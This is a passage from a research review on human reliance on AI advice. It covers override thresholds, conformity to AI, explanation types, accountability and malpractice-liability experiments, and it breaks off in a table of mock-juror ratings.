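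Correlated errors also limit how much a colleague can help. Berger and colleagues examined cases where one person disagreed with the AI and a second person had answered without seeing the AI's advice. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. A colleague who independently agrees with the AI may therefore have made the same mistake. In all ten datasets, letting the second person break the tie was still more accurate than giving the first person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the method gained more from confirming its correct answers than it lost from confirming its errors.

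A second AI can mislead in the same way. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament with teams drawn from 23 experienced players. Each team gave an answer, saw the answers of two AI agents and then made a final decision. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when both agents gave the same wrong answer. When a team and one agent gave the same wrong answer and the other agent was correct, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

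### The cost of each mistake

Being probably wrong is not always a good enough reason to defer, because the two possible mistakes may differ in cost. Let $C_o$ be the cost of overriding the AI when it was right and $C_c$ the cost of complying when it was wrong. If $P$ is the person's chance of being right, overriding has an expected cost of $(1-P)C_o$ and complying has an expected cost of $P C_c$. Overriding is the better choice when

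$P > \dfrac{C_o}{C_o + C_c}$

The right-hand side is the override threshold. Overriding is the better choice when the probability that you are right and the AI is wrong is above this threshold. It is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad and 0.67 when a wrong override is twice as bad as wrong compliance. The person with a 29% chance of being right should defer in both cases. But if wrong compliance is three times as bad as a wrong override, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the same person should override the AI even though they think it is probably right. Someone who doubts a chatbot's instruction to open a port in a firewall may be in this position, if leaving the port closed is only a minor inconvenience.

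How strong a sign of error has to be also depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the example, the sign had to favour the person by a factor of 2.4 when the two mistakes were equally bad. If a wrong override is twice as bad as wrong compliance, the factor doubles to 4.9. The loss from a wrong override, $C_o$, can include legal blame, so a threshold that makes sense for an employee may be too high for the people the decision affects.

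Guo and colleagues also compare decisions by their expected payoff, and note that some cases of following wrong advice matter much more than others. Siding with an AI that turns out to be wrong is reasonable if the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right, but a poor choice if the person was far more likely to be right. Simply counting how many wrong answers people followed doesn't separate these cases.

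### Which doubts people act on

People often defer less than they should by this reasoning. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People adopted its answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. On these averages, they settled about 52% of disagreements correctly, while always siding with the AI would have settled about 62% correctly.

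Results for individual tasks differ widely from the average. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the hotel-review experiment and found that participants would have done better by always following the AI, whichever explanation accompanied its answers. They also reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law-school admission test, where the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants in that experiment followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

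In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked with an AI, to see how they decided when to rely on it. Most had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Everyone did 16 cases alone and then repeated them with the AI, which was right on ten and wrong on six.

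Some participants overrode the AI because they had a strong intuition about the answer. One knew that hauling private goods pays well and ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver's income. Others overrode it because its explanation contradicted what they knew, for example by giving too little weight to age. Participants also overrode it when they saw signs that it was unreliable on that case.

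Each AI answer came with one of two types of explanation. Feature-based explanations showed how much each detail, such as a person's age or a word in their biography, had pushed the AI towards its answer. Example-based explanations showed two similar past cases, with the AI's answer and the correct answer for each. Across both tasks combined, participants who had answered correctly on their own kept their answer despite a wrong AI answer in 13 of 31 cases with feature-based explanations (42%) and 24 of 38 with example-based explanations (63%).

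Chen and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations disrupted people's intuition. In the biography task, the explanation highlighted words in the text. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. Participants were also more likely to say that their intuition was weak. In the 18 cases where participants gave up a correct answer, eight were because their intuition was weak and six were because the explanation seemed sensible. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. Those four seem to be cases of following an answer despite doubting it, although a person can reject an explanation without believing that the answer is wrong.

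The examples were more useful because they sometimes showed that the AI had been wrong on both similar cases, which was a strong sign of error. When participants had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 13 of the 15 cases with this sign and in 11 of the 23 without it. They were right to take the sign seriously, because two wrong examples appeared 23 times alongside a wrong answer from the AI and never alongside a right one. The sign therefore easily exceeded the factor of 2.4.

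Participants sometimes acted on much weaker signs. In six cases with feature-based explanations, they dropped a correct answer that the AI shared, mainly because they objected to a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of one feature. These counts are small and come from an exploratory study, but they fit the view that people need better evidence about the particular answer more than general encouragement to be sceptical.

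### Confidence and expertise

People who are more confident in their own answers override AI more often, as they should if their confidence matches their accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 trials in which 27 people disagreed with an AI. Those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, where 1 would mean no relationship).

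But confidence can affect how much people rely on an AI without helping them find its errors. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could request a plan written by ChatGPT. People who were less confident in themselves, or more confident in the AI, requested its plan more often and copied it more closely. The researchers had removed one important step from each AI plan. Participants included that step in 15% of the plans they wrote with the AI's help and 30% of those they wrote without it. Neither kind of confidence predicted whether they included it, though so few did that a relationship would have been hard to detect.

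Believing yourself an expert can also lead you to reject good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people personal finance questions. Each question had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. Among participants who received advice on every question, those who rated their own financial skill highly switched to the recommended option 38.2% of the time on the last two questions, compared with 73.4% for everyone else.

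Many of these refusals did no harm, because the person had already chosen the other good option. But the self-rated experts also turned down advice that would have helped them. When their first choice was poor, they accepted the AI's recommendation 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, though this drop was only marginally significant. The advice had not got worse, and nobody had told them whether they or the AI had been right. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment.

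Actual experience brings a similar trade-off. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices on tutoring decisions and found that the novices followed the AI more. They made more errors when it was wrong but were more accurate overall because it was usually right. The novices would have seemed the worse decision-makers if judged only by the wrong answers they followed.

Expertise helps most when it supplies a specific reason. In the trivia tournament, a researcher watched the recordings and noted why teams chose their final answers. Teams were right 92.4% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject, but only 52.3% of the time when they relied on the confidence scores that the AI agents displayed. Gor and colleagues explain that the scores were not comparable between agents and were nearly useless for settling disagreements.

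### Cadets and the general public

Military cadets seem to follow wrong advice less often than other people their age. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, and told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested.

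On the easier questions, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct, so they understate how often participants followed wrong advice when they received it. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

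The public may have had better reason to defer than the cadets. In the practice rounds, the public were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the cadets were right 77% of the time. Under the disagreement formula, someone who is guessing should follow any adviser who does better than chance. The adjusted rates account for practice scores, but five practice questions measure skill only roughly.

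Cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they had been told about the adviser. Across AI and human advisers, cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public switched about equally often (11.7% and 11.4%). Relying on such a description is a sensible way to estimate $a$, even though it had no bearing on whether the advice in this experiment was right.

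Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they cannot show it because the cadets volunteered, knew more about AI than the public, and took part in 2025 rather than 2022. The researchers also did not ask whether participants doubted the advice on each trial, so the cadets may have noticed more errors or been more willing to act on the errors they noticed.

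### Overriding wrong answers without overriding right ones

Encouraging people to act on their doubts will also lead them to discard some correct advice. A good remedy must therefore increase overrides of wrong answers more than overrides of correct ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measures the two separately, as "corrective" and "detrimental" overrides.

When the AI is usually right, a warning has to raise overrides of wrong answers much more than overrides of right ones to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, and they disagree on about 36 of 100 questions. The AI is wrong in 10.5 of those disagreements and right in 25.5. A warning that raises overrides by 20 percentage points when the AI is wrong and by 10 when it is right would prevent 2.1 errors and cause about 2.6. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the warning helps only when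 the first increase is more than 2.4 times the second.

The West Point comparison may only appear to meet this standard. The cadets followed less wrong advice than the public did and rejected correct advice about as often (44.4% and 45.1% of trials), but those figures may be misleading. The 236 cadets answered five easy questions each, and about 44% of all questions came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues use in their comparison. They therefore seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, so a cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed may count as having rejected its advice.

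In a cleaner comparison, based on Chen and colleagues' counts, participants who had started with the right answer overrode wrong advice 21 percentage points more often with examples than with feature-based explanations. Those who had started with a wrong answer also overrode correct advice about 10 points more often with examples (16 of 42 cases versus 10 of 35). The first increase was about 2.2 times the second. This was a clear gain in their study, where the AI was wrong in nearly half of the disagreements, but with the more accurate AI in the earlier example, the benefit and harm would roughly cancel out. When participants and the AI had started with the same wrong answer, participants corrected it in 10 of 40 cases with examples and 3 of 47 with feature-based explanations.

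## The discomfort of disagreeing with an AI

The calculations so far assume that a person cares only about getting the answer right. But contradicting an adviser can be unpleasant in itself, which may lead people to follow an answer they have good reason to reject. Psychologists study this as part of conformity, people's tendency to change what they say or do to match others.

*Moral conformity in a digital world* credits Deutsch and Gerard (1955) with distinguishing two reasons people conform. Under informational influence, people treat others as a better source of knowledge ("it probably knows better"), though they may still have some doubt. Under normative influence, they want to fit in and win approval ("I would rather not dissent"), which can lead them to give an answer they are sure is wrong.

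### Asch's line experiments

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic conformity experiments in the 1950s. He put one real participant in a room with six to eight people secretly working for him and asked everyone which of three lines matched another line in length. The answer was obvious, but on some rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer, most of them before the participant's turn. According to *The power of social influence*, Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on an average of 36.8% of those rounds. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, where the average was 25%.

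About two thirds of the answers on these rounds were therefore independent, and some participants never conformed, as *Manufacturing Pessimism* stresses in a critique of how social psychologists present their field. According to FORRT's textbook chapter *Conformity*, some of those who did conform came to doubt their own judgment, and others wanted to avoid rejection. So even when the right answer is obvious, a person who gives the wrong one may not be sure it is wrong.

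### Wrong advice about easy images

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, used a set-up inspired by this research to study AI advice. In four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers, people paid to do small online jobs, classified images with AI recommendations. The workers could do the task perfectly without help, but when the AI recommended a wrong answer, a substantial share followed it anyway.

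The project began with a short paper, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020), which tested workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers made simple visual judgments after seeing misleading advice. The advice was more persuasive when they thought an AI had calculated it than when they thought it came from a crowd of people.

A later conference version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), reported three studies with 1,085 participants. Workers followed clearly wrong AI recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, and were less likely to follow identical recommendations from humans. This range comes from the three 2023 studies, not the four from 2025. The percentages are shares of tasks, so 26.5% could mean that about a quarter of the workers always followed the AI or that every worker followed it about a quarter of the time.

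In both the 2023 and 2025 versions, workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. Perceived impact therefore predicts whether people will reject a wrong answer, at least on tasks where the right one is easy to see.

### Discomfort as a mediator

Earlier researchers had attributed overreliance mainly to people's confidence in the AI's judgment or their wish to save attention. In their 2025 article, Liel and Zalmanson proposed normative pressure as another cause. They argue that algorithms gain legitimacy from the social and work structures in which people use them. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI and found that it partially mediated overreliance.

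A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. In the simplest form of the analysis,

$c = c' + ab$

where $c$ is the total effect of the cause, $a$ is its effect on the mediator, and $b$ is the mediator's effect on the outcome. The product $ab$ is the part of the effect that passes through the mediator, and $c'$ is the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that presenting wrong advice as an AI's raises the rate at which people follow it by 20 percentage points. If 6 of those points pass through discomfort, the other 14 have some other explanation. Mediation is partial when both parts are above zero.

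The finding is evidence that discomfort partly explains why people follow wrong advice, but weaker evidence that discomfort causes them to follow it. Researchers can randomly assign advice but not discomfort, so $b$ rests on a correlation. A worker who suspects that the AI knows better may feel uneasy about contradicting it and also follow its advice, in which case informational influence would produce both. Discomfort at disagreeing is also a broad measure that could include embarrassment, worry about the consequences, or unease at not being sure.

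### Other reasons to copy a wrong label

Crowd-workers have a practical reason to avoid disagreeing with an AI. Clients can refuse to pay for work they consider poor, and a record of refusals can shut a worker out of later jobs. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), for example, recruited only crowd-workers whose clients had approved at least 95% of their past work. A worker who suspects that the client will check answers against the AI's labels might copy a label they know is wrong. The worker would still be following the AI despite doubting it, and this would probably look like discomfort at disagreeing, but the cause would be fear of the client rather than reluctance to contradict a machine.

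Saving effort is a less complete explanation. A worker could copy the AI's label without looking closely at the image, and would then have no doubts to suppress. But copying a human's label saves just as much effort, and workers in the 2023 version copied human labels less often. Effort could explain that difference only if workers also thought the AI was more accurate and so needed less checking.

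Workers may also have wondered whether they had misunderstood the task. If an AI gives an obviously wrong label to a clear picture, the client might be using the category in an unusual way. This doubt is a form of informational influence, but it concerns the instructions rather than the image. In an experiment on moral dilemmas reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), one participant heard an AI give the opposite answer and wondered whether he had misread the question. He reread it and kept his own answer, but someone paid by the task might not stop to reread.

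The effect of perceived impact does not settle which explanation is right. The override threshold in the last section compared the cost of a wrong override, $C_o$, with the cost of wrong compliance, $C_c$. Discomfort is a cost of disagreeing whether or not the person turns out to be right. If that cost is $D$ and $P$ is again the person's chance of being right, overriding is the better choice when

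$P > \dfrac{C_o + D}{C_o + C_c}$

For a worker who is certain of the right label, $P = 1$ and the condition reduces to $C_c > D$. If a wrong label seems harmless, even slight discomfort makes copying the AI the easier choice. When the worker thinks the label will affect someone's life, $C_c$ rises and overriding becomes worthwhile. This fits what Liel and Zalmanson found, but $D$ could equally stand for the risk of losing pay or the effort of looking at the image.

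### An earlier experiment on health questions

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) found in *Right, No Matter Why* that people moved their opinions towards advice that many of them considered poor. They asked 300 people in the United States to rate ten health statements from -10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), before and after seeing a verdict from a simulated AI fact-checker. The verdict was wrong for half the statements. Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw an explanation, either a plausible one written by ChatGPT or a bad one, such as one that mentioned cats when the statement was about humans.

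Between about 40% and 90% of participants moved towards the AI's verdict, depending on the statement and the type of explanation. Bad explanations shifted opinions about as much as giving no explanation did, and plausible ones shifted them somewhat more. Participants' trust in the system was only weakly to moderately related to how far they moved.

Sergeeva and colleagues report that 42% of those who received bad explanations complained about the quality of the advice, while 41% to 79% of the same group moved towards it, depending on the statement. These percentages don't show how many people did both. The overlap must be at least 21% of the group on the statement where 79% moved, since the two figures add up to 121%, but there may have been none on the statement where 41% moved.

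A small shift on a 21-point scale is also different from accepting an answer. Someone who moves from -6 to -4 still thinks the statement is false, and may be giving sensible weight to a second opinion. Every participant had to rate the statement again after seeing a verdict, which may have suggested that the researchers expected a change. With little incentive to be accurate, participants had no strong reason to resist that suggestion. The experiment shows that poor advice can still influence people, but it did not measure whether they felt uncomfortable rejecting that advice.

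### Saying one thing and writing another

Normative influence should be strongest when others can hear the answer, so one way to detect it is to ask people twice, aloud and on paper. Venerina and colleagues did this with 165 people in Russia, including a control group that answered without outside influence. The others answered 18 moral dilemmas aloud and then filled in an individual form. One group answered during a video call with six confederates. Another heard a single synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, and a third heard the same kind of voice give brief reasons for its choices. On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates or the supposed AI went against common moral opinion.

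In the group with human confederates, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 0.8% with the AI that gave no reasons and 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons. People largely ignored the AI that gave no reasons, so they had few insincere answers to take back. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, but their written answers almost always matched what they had said aloud, so they seem to have been persuaded.

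Participants' comments fit this reading. People in the human group spoke of pressure and fear of judgment, while one person in the group without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" The comparison is not quite even, however, because six people contradicted each participant in the human group and only one voice did in the others. The researchers also presented the AI as taking part in the same task, whereas Liel and Zalmanson's workers encountered AI as part of a paid job, where the client may have seemed to endorse it.

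Venerina and colleagues also measured participants' moods before and after the session. Negative feelings rose slightly, by about the same amount in every group, including the control group. This is weak evidence that disagreeing with an AI isn't upsetting, because the questionnaire also detected no extra distress in the group that faced six people. The questionnaire was probably too general to pick up brief discomfort about particular answers.

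### Several AIs at once

People may feel little social pressure from AIs, even when several give advice. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs on whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. Participants then rated whether the AI had felt pushy or put pressure on them, and the average ratings were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

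Only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, the reoffending task with five AIs, showed a relationship between these ratings and how often people switched answers. If the nine tests were independent, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one such result at the usual 5% significance level even if no relationship existed ($1 - 0.95^9$). But each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A few participants did describe normative pressure. One wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along."

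Unanimous panels had a much stronger effect on behaviour than split ones. On the income task with three AIs, people who disagreed with the panel switched 84% of the time when it was unanimous and 44% when it was split. When they were right and the panel was wrong, they kept their answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% against a split one. Some of this may be social pressure, as in Asch's experiments, but agreement between several imperfect advisers is also evidence that their answer is right. Some participants said they had gone with the majority because it seemed more likely to be correct.

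### Separating belief from pressure

Another approach is to fix each adviser's accuracy and test whether people give the advice more weight than that accuracy justifies. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, asked 60 people to act as an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. Participants learned one symptom and saw up to three earlier diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. They knew that the symptom and the earlier diagnoses were each correct 66.7% of the time.

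A person who combined the evidence correctly would give every piece a weight of 1. Participants gave their own symptom a weight of 1.41, human advice 1.00 and AI advice 0.87. Zhong and colleagues treat the gap between human and AI advice as normative influence, since the two were equally accurate. They acknowledge that participants may not have believed the AI was as accurate as the human clinicians. Either way, participants gave the AI's advice too little weight, which is hard to reconcile with strong pressure to agree with it. The preference for human advice disappeared in a second study, in which the advisers differed in accuracy.

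Other experiments have found the opposite preference. In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) showed 354 adults in South Korea identical opinions under either the names of well-known AI services or ordinary human names. People moved further towards the opinions with AI names. They also moved further towards opinions they rated as credible, but the AI names still had an effect after the researchers accounted for those ratings. The AI names may therefore have influenced people for reasons other than belief in the AI's accuracy, though credibility ratings measure that belief imperfectly.

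The same study gives little sign that people agree with AI to feel accepted. Participants who reported more social exclusion or loneliness conformed less to the AI opinions, the opposite of what would be expected if they were seeking the AI's acceptance. Exclusion had no clear relationship with conformity to human opinions, so it may have been a poor test of normative influence in this setting.

The type of task may partly explain why these studies disagree. Hedrih (2023), in *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks*, describes research in which people conformed more to an AI when counting and more to humans when interpreting images. *The Type of Task Matters*, with 245 participants, also found more conformity to AI than to humans when people counted dots. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind. If the pattern is real, people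 may have conformed more to AI in Liel and Zalmanson's image tasks partly because they believed computers are good at such work.

### Robots, chat assistants and professionals

Adults appear more independent in experiments with robots than in the crowd-worker studies. Zhong and colleagues report in their review that, in line-judgment tasks like Asch's, robots and on-screen characters mostly failed to produce normative conformity unless they had strongly human features. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) summarises research in which children under ten often conformed to robots, while adults resisted in many studies but not all.

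González-Oliveras and colleagues had a robot work through a geometry problem with 22 secondary-school students and argue for a wrong solution, so the students had to defend their reasoning in conversation. All of them had already produced evidence for the right solution. Three accepted the robot's solution immediately, 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight never accepted it. During the debate, the students who eventually gave in seemed to become less sure of themselves and to trust the robot's information more, which suggests that the robot persuaded them. Because the study had so few students and no comparison group, the researchers treat this as a hypothesis for later work.

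Chat assistants are more like this robot than like the image labels in Liel and Zalmanson's task, because they can give reasons and answer objections. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong answer after a discussion may therefore have stopped doubting it during the discussion. Discomfort could still matter if a user feels rude objecting again, but none of these experiments measured that in long conversations with a chatbot.

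Liel and Zalmanson's results suggest reasons why professionals might be either more or less willing than crowd-workers to disagree with an AI. Decisions about patients or defendants usually have a higher impact than image labels, which should make people readier to disagree. The dermatologists described earlier seldom gave up a correct answer, which fits this expectation, though their expertise may explain it just as well. But an employer that builds an AI into official procedures gives it the kind of legitimacy that Liel and Zalmanson think creates pressure, and an employee may fear formal blame for departing from its advice. Routine work can also make individual decisions feel unimportant even when they aren't, so a radiologist on the fiftieth scan of the day may behave more like the crowd-workers than we would expect given the importance of the decision.

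## Accountability, liability and the cost of overriding

People who expect to answer for a decision may check an AI's advice more carefully, or they may become more willing to follow advice they doubt. Which they do depends largely on what they expect to answer for. Someone whose manager will ask why a result was wrong has reason to look for errors, but if the manager will ask only why someone departed from the AI's advice, the easiest way to avoid the question is to follow it.

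Accountability here means having to justify one's conduct to someone else, while responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. A recruiter is responsible for picking suitable applicants, and becomes accountable when the employer can demand reasons for the choice.

### Answering for accuracy

Early experiments on automation bias used simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a typical task. Eighty students steered an aircraft symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six its recommendation conflicted with the gauges or the map. Missing an event that the aid does not announce is an omission error. Following a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence, is a commission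 error.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they remembered that the instruments were always accurate, and they thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their general doubts about the aid did not stop them from following its wrong recommendations. They may not have noticed that the instruments contradicted the aid, though, since a student busy with the joystick could easily have missed a gauge. The aid still helped overall, because students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

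In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias. According to *Check the box!* (2023), an article about AI in recruitment, participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, checked the system's recommendations more and made better decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, credits accountability with reducing both omission and commission errors. More checking would help mainly by exposing errors that people would otherwise have missed. It is less clear whether accountability also made participants more willing to act on doubts they already had.

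By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation bias* (1998) that making professional pilots accountable during simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots may have felt accountable already because lives depend on their work. Volunteers also expect an experimenter to judge them, which makes accountability hard to vary in a laboratory.

Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability in work with automation, both about people monitoring a system. Wilkins then ran another, with no authority figure in the room, in which forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while Wilkins told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not on the other eight measures, including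 workload. Telling people that nobody is collecting data may make them careless, so the comparison could overstate the effect of expecting an interview. The scores also reflect cooperation in a game, which is quite different from spotting wrong advice.

A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience. Employees usually do, so if a manager has bought an AI system and often praises it, employees can guess which answer will need the least explaining.

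### Reminding recruiters that they are responsible

The experiment in *Check the box!* compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning about errors. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using an AI dashboard that scored their suitability. In both tasks, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated another because it did not recognise an academic title.

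One group received only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The responsibility group read instead that European data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

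The responsibility group felt more responsible than the others but did not check significantly more than the group that had read only the description. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who had read the warning opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the description-only group and 10.5 in the responsibility group. In the second, they spent about 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the description-only group.

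Neither instruction led to significantly better choices. Every group picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. In the second task, people also did their extra reading in the chatbot conversations, but the dashboard's errors were visible in the applicants' professional profiles, not in the conversations. People who had read the warning nevertheless worked harder and rated their own decisions higher than the description-only group did, at 4.26 against 3.72 out of 5.

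*Check the box!* offers one explanation for the weak effect of the responsibility instruction. In earlier research, people performed better when they were accountable for how they made a decision, but not when they were accountable for its outcome. This explanation fits only partly, since participants were told they would be asked about their reasoning. Another possibility is that a reminder of responsibility gives people no reason to suspect any particular answer, while a warning at least tells them there may be errors.

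### Blame for overriding an AI that was right

If a doctor overrides a correct AI finding and the patient is harmed, the doctor may have to explain that decision in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment on this issue, published by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors in malpractice cases. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died in the other.

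The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made errors.

In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, compared with about 56% when the story contained no AI and 50% when the AI had also missed it. Overriding a correct AI therefore raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points over working alone.

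Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. If an AI calls 1,000 scans normal and ten of them contain a bleed, the rate is 1%. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants this rate cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says that people who know AI is imperfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it, and suspects that many otherwise think of AI as "magic".

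These results suggest that legal blame can raise the threshold for overriding the AI, but they cover only missed bleeds. A radiologist reading a scan also weighs the risk of a false alarm, which participants did not judge. If the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist doubts it, the 72.9% figure applies to wrongly overriding the AI, while wrongly complying causes a false alarm. If the AI finds nothing and the radiologist suspects a bleed, the 50% figure applies to wrongly complying, while wrongly overriding causes a false alarm.

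If jurors are more forgiving of false alarms than of missed bleeds, fear of blame should push radiologists to go along with an AI that finds something but to overrule one that finds nothing. False alarms can also do harm, however. In the stroke case, one could keep a patient from receiving a drug that dissolves clots.

### Credit for reading the scan first

Bernstein's group then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026) reports how 282 mock jurors judged a variant of the brain case. The AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received the clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Depending on the version jurors saw, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without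 the AI and then with its result.

After the single reading, 106 of 142 jurors (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after the single reading, but the increase calculated from these counts is about 41%.

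When the radiologist read the scan twice, the first time before seeing the AI's result, blame fell to about the level found in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, although jurors could have been harsher on someone who missed the bleed both times. The jurors were judging whether the radiologist met the duty of care, and a second reading is evidence of care. A radiologist who had already reached a conclusion alone may also have seemed less reckless in standing by it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the radiologist who reached a conclusion before seeing the AI's result also read the scan one more time.

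The result suggests that a doctor who doubts an AI can disagree with it more safely if there is a record of the doctor's independent work. But AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading every scan twice also takes time. The mock jurors read a short scenario and answered alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors.

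### The same treatment, with and without the AI's approval

Rejecting an AI's advice often means departing from normal practice too, so jurors may be punishing either one. An experiment on cancer treatment separates the two. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran the original version with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated it with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas lay juries usually decide American cases.

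Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician had either accepted the advice or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

US adults gave an average rating of 5.45 when the physician accepted advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 when the physician rejected it. But the physician who rejected this advice also gave a nonstandard dose. Grouping the average ratings by dose separates rejecting the advice from departing from the standard dose.

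| Who judged | Standard dose, following the AI | Standard dose, against the AI | Nonstandard dose, following the AI | Nonstandard dose, against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

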